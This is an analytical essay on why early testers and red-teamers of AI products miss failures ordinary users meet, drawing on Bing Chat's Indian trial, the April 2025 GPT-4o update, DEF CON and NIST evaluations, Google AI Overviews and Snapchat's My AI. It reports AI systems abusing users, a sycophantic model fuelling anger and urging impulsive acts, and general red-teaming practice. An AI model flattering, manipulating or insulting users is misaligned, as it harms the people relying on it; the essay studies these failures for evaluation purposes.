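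According to the same summary, OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, gave a similar account in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set a strong precedent for more powerful ones. Microsoft has said that GPT-4 went through the board's review, which can be true of the February launch even if the Indian test took place before the review.

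### Why didn't the early evidence help?

The Indian users may have differed from the people who came later. Microsoft has not said how many Indian users there were, how it chose them or how long their conversations ran. The February users included people who liked long, provocative conversations, some of whom wrote for newspapers. If most of the Indian users asked only a question or two, hostile replies would have been rarer among them, which would explain the quiet year Parakhin described.

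That can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta also argued with the chatbot and got abuse in return. People were also provoking chatbots to see what would happen before February, whatever Microsoft had envisioned. The company's remark about long chats concerns *internal* testing, so it helps explain why employees missed the problem, but not why a complaint from an outside user had no effect.

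The evidence is better for a second explanation, that the test exposed the fault and Microsoft missed the report. The complaint was on Microsoft's own forum, the representative who answered it didn't recognize the product, and Parakhin conceded that his team had overlooked cases. If Microsoft never told the users that they were testing something, they had no reason to look for a better place to complain. (And most people who get a nasty reply complain to nobody, so one thread may stand for many conversations.)

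Nothing public shows that anyone senior read Gupta's post before the launch, so Microsoft's leaders may have missed it rather than dismissed it. Microsoft does seem to have discounted a more general warning. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned the company about launching too early and said that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange replies. Executives who had heard this warning had good reason to look for complaints from the trial.

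The last possibility is that the old evidence no longer applied because the model had changed. This is plainly true of the early part of the trial. Microsoft started the trial in late 2020 but didn't receive the new model until the summer of 2022, so users were talking to a different model until then. Parakhin's year without complaints began before that summer, so it is weaker evidence about Bing Chat than he implied.

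The complaint is harder to dismiss. Gupta posted it after Microsoft had received the new model, in a year when the company was testing GPT-4 in India. Nobody has shown which model produced the replies Gupta received. If it was an early GPT-4, the evidence applied almost directly to the preview. If it was an older model, the same kind of hostility appeared in two models, which suggests that the cause was something they shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or the way such models imitate the tone of a quarrel.

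When a company replaces a model, the old model's good results lose much of their value, because the new model may fail where the old one didn't. A known fault, however, should stay on the list until somebody has checked that it is gone. A Microsoft employee could have checked easily by typing Gupta's side of the conversation into the new version and reading the answers. Ribas later wrote that his team learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab, but some of what they learned had been available on the forum since November.

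### Finding a fault and measuring its rate

A small trial in one country can reveal a fault without giving a good estimate of how common it is. If one conversation in 2,000 turns hostile, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 92% chance of including at least one hostile conversation (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000). The trial's users don't have to resemble the later public very closely, as long as a few of them do what some later users will do and somebody reads what they report.

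Suppose the company finds one hostile conversation among the 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200,000 to one in 900. At a million conversations a day, that means between 5 and about 1,100 hostile ones. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so if people in the next country hold longer conversations, the rate there could fall outside it.

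Microsoft was probably right to tell its testers that most of them would never run into the problem. But as with the flagged DALL·E 2 images, a small share of a large total can still be a lot. If 1% of conversations have 50 or more messages, a service with a million conversations a day will have 10,000 that go well beyond the 15 questions at which the company had noticed trouble.

### What one country can show about the others

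Microsoft has given no public reason for choosing India. The likely attractions of such a market are its very large number of internet users, many of whom read English, and the lower chance that a mistake there will make front-page news in the United States. India is also an important market, with around 180 million monthly ChatGPT users according to Madhyamam.

Gupta's conversation and the later ones that made headlines were all in English, so a trial in India could reveal a fault that would also appear in the United States. The trial would have been a much poorer guide to conversations in Hindi or Indonesian, even among people on the same street. Companies rely largely on examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to build filters that catch the ones it doesn't refuse. They have far more examples in English than in most other languages, so a safeguard that works in English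 may fail when the same request is translated.

A combined figure can hide such a gap. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 English conversations and 5 of every 1,000 Indonesian ones. A trial in which 95% of conversations are in English will find a combined rate of 1.2 per 1,000. If the company then expands to a market where 80% are in Indonesian, the rate will rise to 4.2 per 1,000, even though the model and its filters haven't changed. Reporting each language separately would reveal the problem if the trial included enough Indonesian conversations to measure their rate. Microsoft's February preview had testers in more than 169 countries, but the 71% approval figure combines them all, so it can't show whether the chatbot served some languages worse than others.

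The device can also affect how people use a chatbot. They may write shorter messages on a phone, or turn to the chatbot at moments when they wouldn't open a laptop. When Microsoft brought Bing Chat to phones in late February, it had about two weeks of evidence from the preview, including less than one week with the caps in place.

Companies sometimes launch a product abroad mainly to test its price. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription to its chatbot, in India in August 2025, before offering it in other countries. People in India and elsewhere were already able to use ChatGPT, so this trial was very different from Sydney's. It could show who subscribes when the fee is low and how they use a larger allowance, but it was less likely to reveal a basic fault in the chatbot. The results also would not fully apply to a richer country, where the same fee is a smaller share of a person's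 income and may attract different subscribers.

Press attention made the largest visible difference in Sydney's case. Gupta's complaint was on a public forum for 89 days before Schmidt drew attention to it, and by then Roose's conversation had made people curious about where else the name Sydney had appeared. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within ten days of the American launch. A company that tests where its failures get little coverage can't rely on journalists to find them, so it has to assign someone to read the complaints.

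## Do expert red-teamers find the failures that ordinary users meet?

A company that doesn't want to depend on complaints can pay red-teamers to look for faults before the public launch. Red-teamers look for the worst that anyone could get out of the system, while the record of early users shows how often it fails at ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or advice about a rash. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes red-teaming as a way to identify failures and field testing, in which people use a system normally, as a way to determine how widespread they are.

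Experts can recognize dangerous answers that most people would miss. For example, a pharmacist will probably notice if a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Ordinary users notice some kinds of failure much more readily than others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 American adults with scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Most participants knew about failures that appear in the output, such as invented facts, although someone who knows that chatbots invent facts can still fail to notice one. Participants were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as a developer's careless use of data.

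### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

Suppose we sort all conversations with a chatbot into kinds. If w_i is the share of conversations of kind *i*, and f_i is the chance that the chatbot fails in one, the failure rate in ordinary use is Σ(w_i × f_i). Red-teamers choose their own conversations and deliberately try the kinds where they expect f to be high, so they can learn a good deal about f for those kinds but almost nothing about w.

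Imagine a chatbot with two faults. It gives dangerous instructions in half of all conversations of a certain hostile and elaborate kind, but only one ordinary conversation in a million is like that. It also leaves an allergen in 2% of the recipes it writes for people who mention an allergy, and one conversation in 200 is a request of this sort. In ordinary use the first fault appears 0.5 times per million conversations and the second 100 times. A red team that spent most of its week on the first fault might nevertheless report 300 dangerous instructions and 4 bad recipes. Its counts would make the first fault look 75 times as common as the second, when in fact the second is 200 times as common as the first. (The company might still be right to fix the first one sooner, if a single success could hurt thousands of people.)

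Red-teamers also find more failures when they put in more effort. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an event in October 2024 at which about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them. A group of 80, or one with four days, would presumably have found more, although the systems would have been no more dangerous.

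*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on the authors' work at Microsoft, includes among its eight lessons that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". A short list of findings is even harder to interpret than a long one, because the system may be robust or the testers may have tried the wrong things.

### Who are the red-teamers?

Red-teamers' backgrounds influence what they test. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) acknowledges that this group was skewed towards people with advanced degrees or long industry experience, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought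 its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about.

OpenAI's admission is about one group of eminent testers, but much red-teaming is more ordinary work. Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) found this when they interviewed 17 people in China who test AI systems or work closely with those who do. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

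Few of the red-teamers interviewed used research on actual users to decide what harms to look for. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view instead. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers, another said people who easily believe others, and a third said only the customers of her company's shopping platform. One company included users in its tests, but it chose aggressive ones and asked them to cause disruption.

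Other testers had little choice about what to look for. One worked on a bot that writes comments under social media posts, and his team checked for a fixed list of keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. This kind of test can show whether a chatbot produces forbidden words, but ordinary users are more likely to encounter faults that aren't on the list.

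Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

The interviews covered only seventeen people, some of whom recruited others and five of whom were university researchers, so we can't infer from them how common these problems are. Practice at the largest American developers may also be quite different. But the interviews explain how a company could run a red-teaming exercise and learn little about its users, even if everyone involved worked hard.

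One interviewee's team, for example, invited psychologists to help build a chatbot for psychological therapy. The psychologists suggested standard questionnaires, which work well when a clinician gives them to a patient. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent the questionnaires, and the team had to shorten them. Although the psychologists understood therapy, they did not know how people would react to receiving it from a machine.

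### The Oxford medical trial

The best evidence on this problem comes from a trial led by University of Oxford researchers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model with extensive medical knowledge helps laypeople.

Doctors wrote ten short medical scenarios, such as a person having a sudden, severe headache. Doctors also decided which answers would count as correct. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling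 an ambulance.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a condition, where the control group's odds of success were about 1.8 times as high.

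In the conversations, many participants left out symptoms that mattered. Just over half of a sample of 30 conversations began with only part of the relevant information. A doctor would have asked about the rest, but the models often answered without asking. They also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

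Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations. The participants often left it out of their answers, perhaps because the models usually suggested other conditions too and gave them little help in choosing. Very roughly, then, the models gave a quarter fewer correct answers when an ordinary person described the case, and the participants left out half of the correct answers the models did give.

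A panel of doctors who typed in the full scenarios would have seen a success rate of about 95%. They might have found a few bad answers for the developer to fix, but they would have had no reason to suspect that the public would succeed only about a third of the time. Simulated users wouldn't have given a reliable warning either. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it did better than the human participants, and its results predicted theirs poorly.

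One limit of the trial is that its participants weren't ill. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions, so the size of the gap could be quite different today. But a better score on medical questions wouldn't necessarily close it, because the models in the trial already scored very well at naming conditions.

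Trials of this size are rare. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about studies that measure how access to AI changes what people can do. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Researchers mostly recruited through partner organizations, social media or targeted outreach, so participants may also differ from the public. Their skill with AI also varies and changes over time. Recruiting people who are good at questioning chatbots could make the gap look smaller than it is.

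### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the Oxford trial, members of the public had problems that expert testing would have missed. At OpenAI in April 2025, however, experts noticed something that users' ratings did not reveal.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later candidly explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

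OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how the update behaved:

| Evidence | What OpenAI did | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ran the model on fixed sets of questions, including tests of personality | Generally good |
| User comparison | Gave the new version to a small number of users and measured ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Had experienced model designers talk to it at length | Some felt that it was slightly "off" |

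None of the tests the company used to approve launches checked for sycophancy. Its safety tests could have blocked the update, but they mostly dealt with malicious users, while the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot use it sincerely.

OpenAI overruled the experts and launched because the results from users were positive. It monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

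The ratings were a poor guide because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. High approval is weak evidence that a model's answers are good for people if the model was trained to win approval.

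A more representative group of testers would probably not have prevented this, because selection bias was a smaller problem than the choice of what to measure. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the users for its comparison, but even a perfectly representative sample would have included many who enjoyed the flattery. Someone whose anger the chatbot has just encouraged may well press thumbs-up. The company also looked at totals, which could hide harm to a single group, such as people who ask for deeply personal advice. OpenAI admitted that this use had grown over the previous year and hadn't been a primary focus.

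The experts' warning is easier to appreciate in hindsight. They never identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say how many others had felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If most had, ignoring a vague objection was more reasonable than it now looks. OpenAI has nevertheless committed to blocking launches on such evidence, even when the ratings are good. That will sometimes delay a harmless update, but the delay seems acceptable when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people in two days and a few more days of testing might reveal what specifically feels off.

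### Does a larger crowd help?

If experts differ from ordinary users, one remedy is to invite more people to test. The best-known attempt was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Austin Carson, one of the organizers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds speak and think differently, so they would test the models differently from company insiders.

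The contest awarded 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, 2,244 contestants made 2,702 submissions. They found it rather hard to make the models break their own rules and very easy to make them state falsehoods.

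The second finding probably does apply to ordinary users, since people who want correct information can also get false answers. The numbers are less useful. Participants and models exchanged nearly 165,000 messages, or about 61 for every submission, but that ratio isn't the models' failure rate, because contestants were hunting for failures, could submit only what they recognized, and had a reason to concentrate on whatever earned points.

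The participants weren't a representative sample of the public either. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* explains that the organizers chose DEF CON partly for its access to hackers. The 220 students they brought in from 18 states broadened the group but made up about a tenth of it. The next year's contest was harder, because participants had to find flaws that the model's published documentation didn't mention. A research fellow at a university policy centre won a grand prize in that contest and wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

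A public red-teaming event can be useful even if its participants are not representative. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public participation as a way to make people more aware of how AI systems fail and to bring communities' concerns into the process. Even a few people from a neglected community can tell a company about a harm that its engineers had not considered.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tried to get closer to normal use when they tested four models for cultural bias with participants from across Asia. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology met in person, and 308 people took part online. The organizers told participants to write as harmless users would. Innocent questions,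 such as which Chinese city is the richest or which Korean province has the prettiest people, drew biased answers. Of the failures that reviewers accepted from the in-person event, 86.1% occurred after a single question.

This is better evidence about ordinary users than a list of elaborate attacks, because anyone might ask such questions. Reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that participants flagged in person (about 60%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 they flagged online (about 61%). The denominators leave out answers that nobody flagged, so these percentages measure how often reviewers agreed with the participants, not how often the models gave biased answers.

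The experts produced about 25 accepted failures each, and the online volunteers about 6. If the counts measured how biased the models are, we would have to conclude that the models were four times worse in person. A likelier reason is that the experts had travelled to Singapore for the purpose and worked at it together, while the volunteers logged in when they had time. IMDA calls its observations "indicative signals", which seems right. (Answers in regional languages made up 69.4% of the accepted failures in person, but it acknowledges that the participants' own language skills affected this figure.)

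### Three tests of the same chatbot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine the different kinds of evidence. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model tests use fixed questions to confirm what a system can do, red-teamers stress-test it, and field testers use it as people normally would. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

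The tasks were deliberately harmless. In one, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for keeping private or dangerous information secret. In the other two, it had to plan meals that respect a person's diet or plan a trip without inventing facts. Red-teamers were told to "break" the chatbot's rules, while field testers were told to talk to it until they had the information they needed.

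Reviewers then read the conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires about them. From these NIST (2025) calculated scores for how far each application fell short of being valid and reliable, where 10 is the worst possible. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed questions | Red-teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: discussing television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
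| C: planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so only the differences within each row are meaningful. The worst score in each row came from a different kind of test. Someone who relied only on red-teaming would have underestimated the problems with B and C, at least as NIST measures them.

The meal planner did worst on the fixed questions, perhaps because of their topics. The eight questions covered a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a wish for nearly raw meat, among other things. Field testers asked about their own diets, and most people don't have coeliac disease. A field test can give a fair picture of the average user and still reveal little about the few whom a bad recipe could put in hospital. Deliberately chosen questions can cover these people even if none of them is a tester.

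The score for application B has a different explanation. Each figure for red-teamers and field testers averages the testers' own ratings with the judgment of reviewers who read their conversations. The reviewers thought B did slightly worse with red-teamers (3.75) than with field testers (3.58), but the field testers rated their own experience much worse, at 5.00. With the other two applications, field testers were more satisfied than the reviewers. For the meal planner, the field testers' score was 2.03 and the reviewers' was 3.56. The two groups answered different questions, so we shouldn't make too much of the gap. Still, the field testers' greater satisfaction with those two applications fits what happened at OpenAI, where people were happy with answers that an expert would have worried about.

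These are small numbers from a pilot, and the reviewers found it hard to agree on what counted as a failure. In the first round, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether a chatbot had broken its rules. After they calibrated their judgments, the result was 49 "yes" and 218 "no". The 18% share of "yes" answers isn't a failure rate for normal use, because some of the pilot's 508 conversations were with people who were trying to cause failures.

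Field testing could eventually show how often ordinary users meet failures. NIST expects it to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" a conversation does good or harm, which a count of red-team findings cannot show. This depends on recruiting people who resemble the target population and letting them behave as they would at home. Telling volunteers to act normally removes the incentive to hunt for faults, but they still know they are in a test, and someone else has chosen the task.

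Field testers also have little to lose. In NIST's questionnaire, they report how likely they would be to cook the meal the chatbot planned, but they don't have to cook it or serve it to a child with a nut allergy. A parent who did might check every ingredient, or might be tired and trust the list.

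## Whom do opt-in, paid, developer and enterprise launches bring in first?

NIST recruited its field testers and gave them a task. In an ordinary launch, the early cohort is whoever meets a condition the company sets, such as signing up, paying a fee, writing software or working for an approved firm. Each condition has practical benefits for the company but also excludes certain people. Knowing who is excluded makes it possible to guess what the first stage will miss, though the obvious guess can be wrong.

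### Volunteers and Google's AI answers

In an opt-in launch, people switch the feature on themselves. Google first offered AI-written search answers this way in 2023. It called them the Search Generative Experience and put them in Search Labs, where people sign up to try unfinished features. An opt-in launch limits the load on the company's computers, and volunteers who know they are trying an experiment are likely to forgive a bad answer. But it leaves out everyone who hasn't heard of the feature or doesn't want it.

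Some early users were impressed. 9to5Google (2024), a technology site that follows the company closely, recalled calling the experiment "scarily sufficient" and finding its accuracy pretty good.

In May 2024 Google renamed the answers AI Overviews and began showing them to everyone in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that they would reach hundreds of millions of searchers by the following week and more than a billion by the end of the year. People soon shared answers that presented a joke about eating rocks as serious or suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

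Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published an explanation on 30 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). Her post, Google's *AI Overviews*, lists the company's tests before the launch: red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a proportion of search traffic. Google therefore had evidence from more than its volunteers, and some of it was fairly representative if that traffic came from ordinary searchers, but the tests did not prevent the errors.

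Reid's main explanation was that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature with many novel searches". This is plausible. If people type a certain question once in every 50 million searches, a test on 100,000 searches has about a 0.2% chance of including it, but a service that handles a billion searches a day will receive it about 20 times daily. One such question hardly matters, but there are a great many of them, and a sample of typical queries leaves them out almost by definition.

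The question about rocks is a different case, because the launch itself produced most of the searches. Practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, a gap Google calls a data void. The AI answer relied on a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website. Google also received nonsensical searches that looked like attempts to produce errors.

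Even a representative sample of the previous month's searches would have contained almost none of these searches, because people began typing them only once there were funny answers to find. Volunteers in Search Labs could also have looked for funny answers, but a silly answer from an experiment was probably less worth sharing than one at the top of Google's ordinary results page.

The advice to put glue on pizza is harder to blame on unusual users, because an ordinary cook might well look up how to keep the cheese on. Google attributed this kind of answer to sarcastic posts on discussion forums. The fault was that the system treated those posts as serious advice, and a red-teamer who looked for jokes among its sources could have found it before the launch.

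We can't tell how much worse the answers were after the launch than during the trial, partly because the product had changed. In the week of the launch, 9to5Google noticed that the AI answers seemed less common than in the trial. The trial's volunteers may also have made the feature look better than it was. The screenshots probably made it look worse than it was, and Google said that many of them were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

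Google published one rate, reporting that it found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Because the rate counts each unique query once, a harmful answer to a question that 100,000 people ask counts the same as one that a single person sees. The rate also excludes answers that are wrong but break no policy, and Google doesn't say whether the glue answer broke one. On accuracy, Google says only that AI Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, an older feature that picks out key information from a web page.

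The volunteers were probably least informative about how much later users would trust the answers, because they had chosen to try an experiment. After the launch, the AI answer appeared above the ordinary results for people who had never decided to use AI and may have assumed that Google had checked it. An error rate counts a wrong answer about a medicine the same for every reader, but the answer is more dangerous to someone who doesn't think to look further.

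### Subscribers and Snapchat's My AI

Charging for early access brings in revenue, limits the number of users, and gives the company some record of who they are. On Snapchat, teenagers made up a larger share of paying users than of all users, although one would expect a fee to keep out people with little money, including most teenagers.

Snap, the company behind the messaging app, added a chatbot called My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology. British subscribers to Snapchat+, a paid version of the app, received it on 27 February 2023. Everyone else on Snapchat in the UK got it 51 days later, on 19 April. The app had 21 million monthly users in the country that May, according to ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator.)

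The ICO investigated the launch, and its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives the share of teenagers at several points but redacts the user numbers.

| Group in the UK | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat+ subscribers, daily | March 2023 | 25.5% |
| My AI users, daily, while only subscribers had it | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
| My AI users, monthly | April 2023 | 13% |
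| All Snapchat users, daily | Reported in May 2024 | 14.5% |

Teenagers made up a much larger share of the subscribers than of all daily users, though the figure for all daily users is from a year later. Based on the first two rows, teenage subscribers were also about 1.6 times as likely as adult subscribers to use the chatbot on a given day.

The teenage shares in the third row, 35.5% before everyone got access and 13% after, can't be compared directly because the first is a daily average and the second is a monthly total. In a monthly total, an adult who tries the chatbot once counts as much as a teenager who uses it every day. If teenagers used it on six days a month and adults on two, teenagers could be 13% of monthly users and still about 31% of users on an average day. The share may therefore have fallen a lot or hardly at all. According to the ICO, the *number* of teenagers who used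 My AI daily rose between March and September.

Minors are often a group that arrives late, but in this launch Snap had seven weeks of evidence about them before it expanded. It doesn't seem to have made much use of it. UK law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Snap finished its first one three days before the launch to subscribers and its second six days before the launch to everyone. Both recorded that the chatbot's risks were worse for users aged 13 to 17, and the regulator provisionally found that neither listed any extra measures to protect them. (Snap said that it kept its detailed risk assessments in other internal documents.)

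This may be because Snap sometimes gives new features to subscribers first to see how its most engaged users receive them. That is a good way to find out whether people like a chatbot, but enthusiasm among teenagers who use the app constantly is at best ambiguous evidence that the chatbot is safe.

Snap met the ICO to discuss My AI on 20 April 2023, the day after opening the chatbot to everyone. Snap declined an informal request for its assessment, so the ICO formally demanded every version of it in May and opened an investigation in June. On 6 October, the ICO issued a preliminary notice that, if confirmed, would have required Snap to stop handling British users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

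The first four versions all rated the risk to teenagers as high even after Snap's precautions, and marked it as accepted. A company that finds such a risk must consult the regulator before going ahead, and Snap had not. Snap replied that its staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium, but somebody had entered the rating wrongly and nobody noticed as the error passed from one version to the next. The Commissioner accepted this explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed statement, but remarked that an important error had survived four versions of a process that Snap called rigorous.

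On 22 November Snap submitted a fifth assessment, which was far more detailed and included measures specific to children. The Commissioner closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice. He found that the fifth version met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult, but he described the risk assessment in the earlier versions as cursory. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

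The case was about how well Snap had assessed the risks to people's data. The Commissioner explicitly made no finding on Snap's wider handling of data in My AI, and he did not measure whether the chatbot's answers had hurt any teenagers. The outcome is therefore no evidence about whether the launch was safe for them.

Some problems could not have appeared among subscribers because the product was different for them. Only Snapchat+ subscribers could remove My AI from the top of their chat list. In its fifth assessment, Snap recognized that other users might wrongly believe the chatbot was using their data even if they never spoke to it. Subscribers had little reason to worry about this because they could remove it.

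Payment can also determine which model people use. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, paid accounts can choose any class of Claude model. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus, then the most capable class, made up 51% of these accounts' use in February. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Opus was used in 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, a companion product for longer tasks. The figures cover different periods and slightly different products, but a company that relied on subscribers' experience would get about half its evidence from a model used in a small share of conversations.

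A survey in the June report offers some indirect evidence about who pays. It covers Claude users in general, but the analysis leaves out anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks, and frequent users presumably have more reason to pay. About 30% of the roughly 9,700 respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Managers made up 23%, compared with 7%. Only 12% of respondents were women.

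People choose whether to answer a survey, so the true mix of frequent users may be less extreme, but it would have to be far less extreme to resemble the public. A fee would probably also select users by income, an effect these figures can't measure. Someone who uses a free chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer would be missing from a paid stage, even though they could lose their home over a wrong answer about an eviction notice.

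### Developers and the people behind their products

OpenAI launched GPT-3 to developers in 2020. In this kind of launch, developers apply to connect their own software to the model through an API. The company learns who its customers are, can hold them to a contract, earns money from each request and can limit how many requests they make. People who can't program have to wait until a developer builds something for them.

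People use AI differently through an API than in a chat window. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 46% of traffic on its own API and 34% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025. API use is also more concentrated. According to the March report, the ten most common tasks accounted for 33% of API use by February 2026, compared with 19% on Claude.ai. A model released first through an API might therefore have an excellent record on a few kinds of work and hardly any record on the rest.

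Developers also leave more to the model. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, meaning the model did the task with little human involvement, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The gap may be smaller now, since the March report found that automation on the API had fallen sharply, but API users were still much more likely to hand over a task with a single instruction.

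The June edition has the most recent comparison of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, with chat and Cowork. Anthropic rated how much the model decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of the gap came from people producing different things with the two kinds of product, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they produced the same thing. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

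Programmers in Claude Code also use Opus far more, in 54% of sessions. But when Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet, a cheaper class of model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. So even if a company found developers who did the same tasks as the public with the same model, those developers would still work differently.

The mix of early users affects which failures appear. Bing Chat behaved strangely in sessions of 15 or more questions, and people who typically write one prompt would seldom have seen this. Developers are more likely to discover the mistakes a model makes when nobody is watching each step, such as deleting a file it should have kept. People who read every reply in a chat window would catch many of these mistakes before they did any damage.

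Rates from the two routes are also hard to compare. According to the March report, Claude Code splits work into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. Suppose a job takes 200 calls and the model wrecks the project in one of them. The failure rate is 0.5% per call but 100% per job, and the programmer will care about the rate per job.

Developer access reaches people who aren't developers, but only through the developers' products. For instance, customer service is a common use of Anthropic's API, so some of these people are customers asking why a company charged them twice. They didn't choose an AI model and may not know which one is answering, so in that respect they resemble the general public more than any volunteer does. But the product probably won't let them discuss much besides their bill.

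My AI shows how much can happen between a model and its final users. According to the ICO's decision, Snap handled a typical text message roughly as follows:

1. Snap added the user's recent messages, an age band, the user's city if they had shared their location, and its own rules for how My AI should behave.
2. OpenAI's model wrote a reply to all of this together.
3. Snap checked the reply against a list of terms and, if it found one, sent the user an error message instead.

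Messages containing certain terms brought up vetted information and self-help resources. Snap also scanned the images people sent. If Snap detected that someone wanted to buy something, Microsoft could add an advertisement to the answer.

If the model gives 20 unsuitable replies in every 100,000 and the app's checks stop 15 of them, the app's users see 5, while the model's developer has all 20 in its logs. A developer that judged the model by complaints from the app's users would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of four. It would discover the error if it later offered the same model without the checks, or if another customer built an app that had none.

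An app built on a model can also make the model look worse than it is. A badly written rule might make a good model rude, or a list of forbidden terms might block a sensible answer about breast cancer. The user will probably complain to the app's maker, and the model's developer may never hear about it. OpenAI faced a version of this problem when the complaint about Sydney in India went to Microsoft's forum.

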